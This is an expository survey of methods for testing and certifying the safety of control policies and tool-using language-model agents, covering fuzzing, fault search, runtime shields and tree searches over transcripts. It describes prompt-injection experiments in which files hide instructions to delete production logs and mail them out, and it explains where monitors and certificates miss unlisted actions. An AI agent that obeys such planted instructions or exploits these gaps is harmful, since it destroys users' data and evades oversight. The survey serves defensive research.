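The updated MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task, largely because it spends little time choosing inputs and so can run more tests. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks for the same reason. On city driving, the results varied widely between repetitions, so the ranking there is less certain.

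The counts are a poor measure of how many distinct problems a policy has, because two failures count as different if either the start state or the run differs at all. When Kang and colleagues grouped the city-driving failures by behaviour, MDPFuzz's 291 failures fell into 2 groups and G-Model's 188 into about 10.

The methods found failures from almost entirely different start states. For an analyst who wants to rule out failures, this is the most important result, because each method missed many failures that the others found, and so none came close to an exhaustive search.

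### Finding the decision that caused a failure

A failing run doesn't show which decision caused the failure. The last action before a crash may have been the only one available, and some failures are unavoidable from the start. To exclude unavoidable failures, Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a more reliable policy succeeded from the same start state. This also excludes avoidable failures that both policies share.

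Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, instead search for any policy that would have avoided the failure. Their method has three steps:

1. A fuzzer follows the policy and looks for a run that ends in a flagged state. When an action has several possible outcomes, the fuzzer favours those that seem closest to a flagged state.
2. For each state on the run, a search determines whether some policy could still have avoided every flagged state from there, whatever the outcomes of its actions.
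3. The program reports the decisions that gave up this possibility, which Jain and colleagues call faults.

A state is *lost* if no policy starting from it can guarantee to avoid the flagged states. Jain and colleagues call such a state unsafe. It need not be flagged itself, because the failure may come later or not at all. For example, a car heading for a wall too fast to stop is in a lost state before it hits anything.

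Formally, let V(s) be 1 if s is lost and 0 if it isn't. Every flagged state has V(s) = 1, and for all other states

V(s) = min over actions a of the max over outcomes s′ of a of V(s′).

The agent picks the best action, and the worst possible outcome of that action follows. To compute V, a program can start with 1 for the flagged states and 0 for all others, then apply the equation repeatedly until nothing changes. An agent that repeats a harmless loop forever counts as safe.

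In the maintenance model, the agent can always stop, so no unflagged state is lost. If a run ends with the production data deleted, the fault is always the delete action. Suppose a clean-up job also runs under the agent's account. It can start at any time, and it deletes the production data if the lock is off and the account has write permission. Both unflagged states that meet these conditions are lost, because stopping no longer prevents the deletion.

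In one run, the agent's actions are enter, load, apply, unlock, and the clean-up job then deletes the data. The agent could still have stopped safely before unlock, so unlock is the fault. If the agent had unlocked first and applied the role file last, the fault would have been apply. A log would show only that the clean-up job deleted the data.

If the start state isn't lost, a failing run contains at least one fault, because it has to pass from a state that isn't lost to one that is. It can contain more than one, because an action is a fault if any of its possible outcomes is lost. The agent can therefore commit a fault, still reach a state that isn't lost, and commit another fault later.

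Jain and colleagues tested the method on planning puzzles, transport problems and control tasks, with networks of 16 to 256 neurons per hidden layer. Their best algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. Finding none in the other 14% is not necessarily an error, since a run that begins in a lost state has no fault. On the block-stacking puzzles, their fuzzer found no failing runs in 1,000 attempts with any of its settings, which does not establish whether those policies are safe.

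The search can also limit how much a policy may change. A state is 1-safe if some policy avoids every flagged state while differing from the tested policy at most once per run. A failure from such a state is easy to repair because changing one decision is enough. The limit did not make it faster to prove states safe. Safe policies often follow a loop, and a changed decision inside the loop counts against the limit on every pass.

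### TarjanSafe and iPI

The second step takes most of the computation. For this step, Jain and colleagues developed TarjanSafe, a depth-first search that uses Tarjan's method for finding loops in a graph. It tries the actions in a state one by one and follows every possible outcome of each. If all outcomes of an action seem safe, it accepts the action. If every action can lead to a lost state, it records the current state as lost. When an outcome leads back to a state on the current path, TarjanSafe provisionally treats that state as safe. It records states as safe only when it returns to the first state of a loop and nothing in the loop depends on an unfinished check.

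TarjanSafe decided almost all test states in well under a second, often because it quickly found a loop in which the agent could stay safe. Standard value iteration, which computes V for all states, almost always ran out of its 12 GB of memory.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes a weakness in TarjanSafe. In the paper's example, each action can lead to either of two states in the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. No state is flagged, so every state is safe. Because the whole model is one loop, TarjanSafe cannot record any state as safe until it returns to the start, and until then it follows every path separately. With 30 layers, the model has 62 states but more than a billion paths.

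A backward search avoids this. It first marks the flagged states as lost, then repeatedly marks any state where every action can lead to a lost state. Its running time is at most proportional to the number of transitions. However, the test problems had so many flagged states that the program ran out of memory while listing them. Storing them as decision diagrams didn't help, because the diagrams grew too large after a few steps.

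Schmalz and Jain therefore developed iPI, which improves a candidate policy in rounds. In each round, it follows the policy from the start state, marks any state it finds to be lost, and changes the policy to avoid the marked states. It stops when the policy can no longer reach a lost state or when it finds that the start state itself is lost. Each unsuccessful round marks at least one new state, so there are at most as many rounds as states.

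In the clean-up job, the first candidate might enter, load, apply and unlock. The first round marks the state after unlocking as lost. The next candidate stops before unlocking and never reaches a lost state, which proves the start state is safe.

In the table, n is the number of states, m is the number of state-action pairs in which the action is available, and b is the largest number of outcomes any action can have. The best cases assume a safe policy exists.

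| Algorithm | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | states in the smallest safe policy | exponential in the number of states |
| Backward search | number of flagged states | b·m |
| iPI | states in the smallest safe policy | b·m·n |

iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast on the earlier test problems. iPI solved almost all problems within one second, including some with 80 whole-number variables that could each take values up to 70. Their speeds differed on a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to avoid obstacles and returns to the left edge whenever it reaches the right. Safe play therefore forms one large loop, as in the layered example. When the start state was safe, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's as the problems got larger. The two were about equally fast when the start state was lost, because both could prove it was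 lost without following every path.

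## When a language-model agent does not fit a finite model

A trained control policy chooses each action based on the current state, so a search can run the policy's network in every state it reaches. A language-model agent chooses its next tool call based on the full transcript of instructions, calls and replies so far. Two runs can reach the same state in the finite model with different transcripts, and the agent may delete the production data after one and stop after the other.

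### When the agent's memory matters

An agent's memory does not invalidate the search if the analyst asks the controller question, which is whether any way of choosing actions could reach a flagged state. The search tries every available action in every state, so it already covers agents that choose from memory, at random or by any other rule. For example, an agent that deletes only if a user mentioned a full disk forty messages ago still follows a sequence that exists in the model. Only the environment has to satisfy the Markov assumption, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current model state and the action, not on earlier events.

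An even weaker assumption is enough for a yes-or-no answer, because the model's author can include every possible outcome of an action as a separate transition. Probabilities require the full assumption, because if a transition happens in 1% of cases after one history and 50% after another, no single number in the model is correct for both.

To answer the policy question of what this particular agent would do, the state has to include everything that affects the agent's choice. Dantas and colleagues note that a state can include the agent's memory and its past calls. For a language model, the state has to include the transcript. The number of possible transcripts is finite, because a language model can read only a limited number of tokens (short pieces of text). But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to visit.

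*Stateful CARS* (2026) gives a condition for merging histories when the environment is deterministic and runs have limited length. Two histories can share a state if exactly the same continuations would follow the rules after both. In practice, such a state can combine the rule automaton's state, the relevant database facts, the agent's permissions and its remaining budget. The condition does not depend on how likely the language model is to choose each continuation. The merged state therefore suits the controller question, but the agent may behave differently after two histories that share it.

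### What a finite model can leave out

Even for the controller question, the finite model can omit something the real system allows. In that case, finding no unsafe sequence in the model does not show that the real system has none.

The state may lack a fact that affects what happens next. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes tools whose replies do not match what they did. For example, an unlock call might turn the lock off and then report a failure. A program that tracks the state from tool replies would still record the lock as on, and would treat delete as unavailable even though it would succeed. The paper proposes checking the actual state before the agent repeats a call.

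Tool arguments are another problem because a file path, a shell command or an account number can take a practically unlimited number of values. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers money using an outdated or ambiguous account number. The agent picks the right tool, and the harm comes entirely from the argument. In a finite model that records only the tool's name, this call is identical to a harmless payment.

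The environment may also react to the agent. An administrator who receives three odd requests in an hour may start refusing them, and a persuasive message may succeed where a blunt one fails. If the reaction depends on something countable, such as the number of requests, the model's state can include that count. If it depends on the wording, the model has to allow every possible reaction.

Finally, the system can change after the search. A software update may add a tool, or somebody may add rights to the stored role file. The old result then no longer describes the system, so the analyst has to search again. A change that only removes actions is harmless, because it cannot create a new unsafe sequence.

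### One missing action

An action missing from the model can invalidate even the strongest kind of negative result. For example, one proof shows that the maintenance agent can never delete the data if nobody can turn the retention lock off. The proof relies on a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave, but a missing action could take the agent out of that set.

Suppose the storage system also has a restore tool, which replaces a directory's contents with an older copy. The lock blocks deletion but not restoration, and the tool does not require write permission. The agent can then destroy the current production data in two actions, enter and restore.

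The search contained no mistake. It covered all eight reachable states, and a checker would confirm that none of the listed actions leads out of the safe set. The search missed Restore because it considered only listed actions and Restore was not among them. A higher bound or more computing time would not have changed that.

The cost certificate for the original model with a request cost of 6 fails in the same way. After the agent enters, the certificate gives a lower bound of 4 on the remaining cost of any harm, but restore costs only 1. A checker can detect this error only if someone gives it the restore transition.

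One remedy is a gate between the agent and its tools that blocks any call it cannot match to a listed action. The software then enforces the assumption that the list is complete, as long as the agent cannot bypass the gate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where such an assumption was false because a misconfiguration gave test environments internet access that Anthropic believed they lacked.

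### Treating the language model as memoryless

One way to answer the policy question is to take away the agent's memory. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, give the language model a new prompt at every step, containing the task and the current state but no history. The resulting policy is

π(s) = O(f(I(s))),

where I turns the state s into a prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from its reply. With a fixed random seed, the same prompt always produces the same reply, so the policy picks exactly one action in each state.

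The program begins in the start state, gets an action from the language model, adds every possible outcome of that action, and repeats this for each new state. It therefore builds only the part of the model that this agent can reach. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of reaching a flagged state. The maintenance agent would need at most 12 prompts, one for each unflagged state.

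Gross and colleagues tested five small open language models on three tasks: driving a taxi without running out of fuel, crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, and trading without going bankrupt. The table compares their probabilities of failure with those of a neural network trained on each task.

| Policy | Out of fuel | Falls into a hole | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
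| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral has zero probability of harm on the ice, but this doesn't show skill. Its policy reaches only four states, so it never gets to the goal, which is six moves from the start. To interpret a probability of harm, readers also need a measure of whether the agent completes its task.

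Generating replies takes most of the running time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the ice task.

The result holds for one combination of language model, prompt, parser and seed. A deployed agent usually samples its words at random. If it deletes the data 5% of the time in some state, a check with one seed has a 95% chance of recording a different action there and missing the deletion. Gross and colleagues could not use the probabilities because the software running their language models did not provide them.

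The result also holds only for agents that actually run without a transcript. Developers could build some agents this way. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), a short program updates a compact state after each step, and the agent reads this state instead of its full history. In two test environments, agents often performed about as well as before, although how much history they could drop varied widely between tasks. Good average performance is no evidence that an agent behaves the same in rare, dangerous situations. But an agent that reads only the compact state cannot respond to anything outside it, so there are fewer situations to check.

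### Estimating an agent's behaviour from logs

An analyst can also leave the agent as it is and estimate its behaviour from recorded runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small finite-state machines from such runs in milliseconds and uses them to predict an agent's next step or an approaching failure. Like any model built only from logs, these machines can omit an unsafe sequence of actions that the agent has not yet taken.

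*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) estimates from logs how often each model state follows another, then, while the agent works, computes the risk of reaching a flagged state. In one example, the flagged state is a running microwave with a fork inside. The estimated risk is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave, at which point the program intervenes. To allow for transitions missing from the logs, the program adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the author considers possible. Transitions that the author has ruled out keep a probability of zero, so the program can still miss a danger if the author rules one out by mistake.

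In tests with a simulated household robot, 40.6% of runs were unsafe without intervention. Stopping the robot whenever the estimated risk exceeded 10% reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%. When the program instead asked the agent to reconsider, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks.

The statistical guarantee assumes that all transitions are independent draws from fixed probabilities. Wang and Sun call this assumption idealised, and it is doubtful for an agent that reads its whole transcript. The estimates also combine the agent's behaviour with the environment's responses, so changing the language model requires collecting new logs.

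### A certificate for any agent behind a filter

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) avoids both problems by estimating only how the environment responds. A filter, called a shield, sits between the language model and its tools. The shield lists the permitted actions for each model state. HALT, which ends the run and hands control to a human, is always permitted. The certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of harm within T calls, and the bound holds however the agent behind the shield chooses its actions. A company can therefore replace the language model without computing a new certificate.

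The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- the model state and the action fix the chances of the next state, whatever else the transcript contains;
- harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe;
- the agent can always halt safely before harm has occurred;
- the environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it.

The author must also list every possible next state for each state and action. Listing extra states only makes the certificate more conservative, but omitting one that can occur invalidates it.

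Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability with which any permitted behaviour can lead from state s to an unsafe state within k calls. It is always 1 for unsafe states and 0 after a halt. For every other state, V₀(s) = 0 and

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each.

Even an agent with a perfect memory cannot exceed this value. To prove it, suppose that no agent can exceed Vₖ₋₁ with k − 1 calls left. With k calls left, the agent picks a permitted action, perhaps at random or because of something early in its transcript. By the Markov assumption, the probabilities of the next state s′ depend only on the current state and the action, and the risk from s′ is at most Vₖ₋₁(s′). The agent's risk is therefore at most an average of the values for the permitted actions, which cannot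 exceed the largest of them, Vₖ(s). An agent that always picks the action with the largest value reaches Vₖ(s) exactly, and it needs to know only the state and the number of calls left.

If every action has one certain outcome and the shield permits every action, V_T(s₀) is 1 when an unsafe sequence of at most T actions exists and 0 otherwise. The recursion then solves the bounded-cost problem when every action has cost 1.

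In practice, the probabilities P are unknown. For each pair of a state and an action, Baheri and Wei use the first n₀ outcomes in the logs and ignore the rest. They fix n₀ before looking at the data because the number of times an agent tries an action can depend on how earlier attempts turned out. The distance between the estimated and true probabilities, added up over all outcomes, is then at most

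β = √((2/n₀) · ln((2ᵐ − 2) · R/δ)),

where m is the number of possible outcomes for the pair, R is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails for any pair. The program assumes the worst probabilities within this distance. It does so by moving up to β/2 of the probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous. If a pair has fewer than n₀ recorded outcomes, the program assumes that the worst listed outcome will occur.

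Suppose the maintenance agent can run an archiving script that might delete the production data. The logs contain 2,000 runs of the script without a deletion. With R = 20 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.082, so the program allows for a 4.1% chance of deletion per run. If the agent can run the script ten times, the worst-case risk is about 34%. To lower that risk to 5%, the company would need about 128,000 harmless runs, or the shield would have to forbid the script. This estimate is very cautious for rare events. A standard bound for an event that never occurred in 2,000 independent trials gives about 0.3% per run at the same confidence level.

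To build the shield, a program starts by permitting every action, then removes actions one at a time until the certified risk is low enough. It gives priority to actions whose removal reduces the risk a lot and that the agent's task rarely requires. The procedure always succeeds, though it may end up permitting only HALT.

### Testing the certificate

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with known probabilities. With a risk limit of 10%, a shield built from 12,000 runs had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They then built shields from 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. However, the first shield was restrictive, forbidding about half of all state-action pairs.

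The second test used a simulated file system with a protected directory. An agent could do harm by giving itself write permission there before it had confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did harm in either way. The table compares five shields built from these logs.

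| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with a hostile agent | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates taken as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The dangerous actions never appeared in the logs, so the shield in the first row estimated their probability of harm as zero and certified zero risk. A hostile agent then did harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's shield instead blocked unseen actions that could lead to harm, so the logs only have to cover normal work, not accidents.

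They then replaced the scripted agent with language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two levels of randomness. Including the scripted agent, there were seven agents, and each completed 150 runs. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe runs ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the agents. With the shield, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe.

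For the largest language model at the lower level of randomness, 31 of the 39 attacks succeeded without the shield. The shield stopped them all without reducing the share of completed tasks. With the shield, the 3-billion-parameter model completed 38.7% of its tasks at this setting, up from 3.3%. It tended to change its permissions too early, and after the shield blocked this, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

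By themselves, 150 clean runs show only that an agent's rate of unsafe runs is below about 2%, with 95% confidence. The stronger guarantee comes from the certificate, so it depends on the certificate's assumptions. Baheri and Wei built the simulated file system themselves, so they could choose facts that describe it completely, an advantage that a company with real servers does not have.

### How much history dependence the certificate can tolerate

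The certificate can allow for small violations of the Markov assumption. Let η be the largest distance between the next-state probabilities after two histories that share the same model state and action. As with β, the distance adds up the differences over all outcomes. A distance of η can move at most η/2 of the probability towards harm at each call, so over T calls the certified risk rises by at most

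Tη/2.

This added risk quickly becomes large. If the certified risk is otherwise zero and the limit over ten calls is 5%, η can be at most 0.01. Over 100 calls, the same η would add 50 percentage points.

Baheri and Wei also tested their logs for the Markov assumption that, once the current state and action are known, the previous state makes no difference to what happens next. In the simulated file system, they found no significant difference in any of the 15 state-action pairs with enough data. When they removed from the state the fact of whether the agent has confirmation, they found a significant difference in 4 of 7 pairs, so the test can detect a missing fact.

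But passing the test does not confirm the assumption, because the test covers only pairs that occur often in the logs and looks back only one step. If an administrator tightened a rule because of something the agent did twenty calls earlier, the test could miss that dependence. Looking further back leaves less data for each case. When the researchers added the previous action, no pair on the grid had enough data to test. In the file system without the confirmation fact, the number of detected violations fell from 4 to 2.

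The test is also too coarse to establish a useful value of η. When the researchers shuffled the file-system data so that history could not matter, the largest distance still exceeded 0.20 by chance in 5% of cases. An analyst who needs η to be at most 0.01 therefore has to justify it from knowledge of how the tools work. If the analyst adds a fact because of a failed test, the certificate should come from separate logs, because the proof does not cover facts chosen with the same data.

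### Searching the tree of histories

A program can answer the policy question for an agent with its full transcript by searching the transcripts themselves. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the possible transcripts form a tree with known probabilities. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) present BOA, a program that searches this tree for harmful behaviour, in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*. They argue that the usual tests miss rare failures because those tests run an agent only once or a few times on each task.

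BOA needs a limit on how improbable a transcript may be. Every token lowers the probability, or equivalently adds to its −log cost, so a fixed limit would exclude all long transcripts. BOA therefore uses a threshold that depends on the length n:

τ(n) = ε · Lₙ.

Here Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens in runs of at least n tokens, and ε is a small fraction chosen by the user. A transcript is within the budget if its probability is at least τ(n). Only the agent's tokens count toward this probability, because BOA treats the environment's replies as fixed by the agent's calls.

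Lin and colleagues describe Lₙ as the probability of a typical text, but it is an average and can be far higher. Suppose the agent always chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability of the chosen token is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, so L₁₀₀ = 0.82¹⁰⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. With ε = 0.01, a 100-token text is within the budget only if it contains the less likely token at most six times. The agent's 100-token texts contain it ten times on average, and only about 12% of them are within the budget, compared with 93% of its ten-token texts. Even a complete search within the budget could therefore leave out most of what an agent does in a long run.

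Within one agent turn, BOA extends the text in chunks of four tokens, with up to ten alternatives at each point. It first explores many different beginnings, then favours branches that look unsafe. When a turn ends with a tool call, BOA executes the call, adds the reply to the transcript and starts a new tree for the next turn. The turns form a larger tree, which BOA explores breadth-first.

Another language model judges whether each finished transcript is safe. If BOA has to stop in the middle of a branch, it lets the agent continue from there five times, for 100 tokens each, and averages the verdicts. It then works back to the start, weighting each branch by its probability. The result is an estimate of the safety score, defined as

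(total probability of the safe transcripts within the budget) / (total probability of all transcripts within the budget).

### What BOA found and how much it covered

Lin and colleagues ran BOA with four language models on 72 prompts from the Agent-SafetyBench test set. They say they chose six prompts from each of eight risk categories, which would give only 48, so the make-up of the set is unclear. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average safety scores, 0.53 and 0.52. All four models had behaved safely on some of the prompts in the usual test, which always takes the most likely token. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 on those prompts, so BOA found unsafe behaviour that the usual test had missed.

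BOA can also compare defences. On seven cases with malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, a warning against such instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.40 to 0.83, while a general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33. Seven cases are too few to rank the defences reliably.

According to Lin and colleagues, BOA can, with enough computing power, certify that it has searched all the probability within the budget. The reported experiments come nowhere near this, for several reasons:

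- Each prompt had a limit of 600 seconds, and a search that hits its limit has not finished.
- The two Qwen models chose each token from up to 20 candidates, so a chunk of four tokens could have up to 160,000 versions. BOA followed at most ten. Ten random draws have about a 90% chance of missing a version with a probability of 1%.
- If 10% of the continuations from some point are harmful, five random ones are all safe 59% of the time.
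- The judge makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues give its accuracy as 91.5%.

BOA also generated little text. For Llama 3.1 70B, it generated only about 1,100 tokens per prompt. A full set of five continuations uses 500 tokens, so that would be enough for continuations at about two points in the tree. The other language models used between 6,700 and 92,900 tokens per prompt, and the average time ranged from 122 to 358 seconds.

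The reported scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities. In the experiments, Lin and colleagues describe the score as the share of explored transcripts that the judge labels safe. BOA's search targets unsafe branches, so this share can be lower than the probability that the agent stays safe.

The unsafe transcripts that BOA finds are still useful evidence, because a person can read each one and check the judge's verdict. A perfect score is much weaker evidence, because it means only that BOA found no harm in the branches it explored. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, scored 1.000 with both defences.

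A tree search could guarantee a limit on the probability of harm by tracking the total probability of the transcripts it has left out. If the transcripts it has followed to the end are all safe and have a total probability of 90%, the probability of harm is at most 10%, assuming correct verdicts and predictable tools. But coverage falls quickly as transcripts get longer. If the ten chunks at each point cover 70% of the probability, the search covers only 17% after five chunks, or 20 tokens.

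### Enumerating tool workflows

Chen and colleagues enumerate sequences of tool calls instead of tokens. In their program, SafeAudit, a language model lists workflows that a user might plausibly start and describes how each could go wrong. The model then turns each workflow into test cases with different users and circumstances. The main experiments used 25 workflows with 20 cases each, for a total of 500 test cases per environment.

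SafeAudit measures what existing safety tests miss. For each existing test set, Chen and colleagues turned the unsafe cases into short rules that would have prevented them. They added these rules to the agent's instructions one by one, then counted how many of SafeAudit's cases were still unsafe.

They summarise the result as more than 20% of unsafe behaviour left uncovered across three test sets and 12 environments. The figure ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% depending on the environment and the language model. It was below 20% in every environment from AgentHarm, one of the three test sets. In a further test on five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5's rates were 6.6% to 13.4% and Qwen3-32B's were 27.8% to 46.4%. These are shares of test cases designed to cause trouble, so they do not estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use.

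Chen and colleagues do not claim that their enumeration is complete, because the space of unsafe interactions is unbounded. The share they uncovered rose with more tests and then levelled off. This could mean that few new patterns remained, or that the language model could no longer generate new ones.

In a finite model with 20 types of call, a program can check all 3.2 million sequences of five calls. SafeAudit tries far fewer patterns but includes the arguments and the user's wording, which the finite model leaves out. In one of its cases, a user asks an agent to deal with an invoice. The agent replies to the right email but takes the payment link from a different one, which may be malicious. In a model with only the types of call, this run looks the same as a correct one. An analyst can replay such cases in the finite model. If a case does not end in a flagged state, the model is missing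 a fact, such as whether the payment link came from the email the user named.
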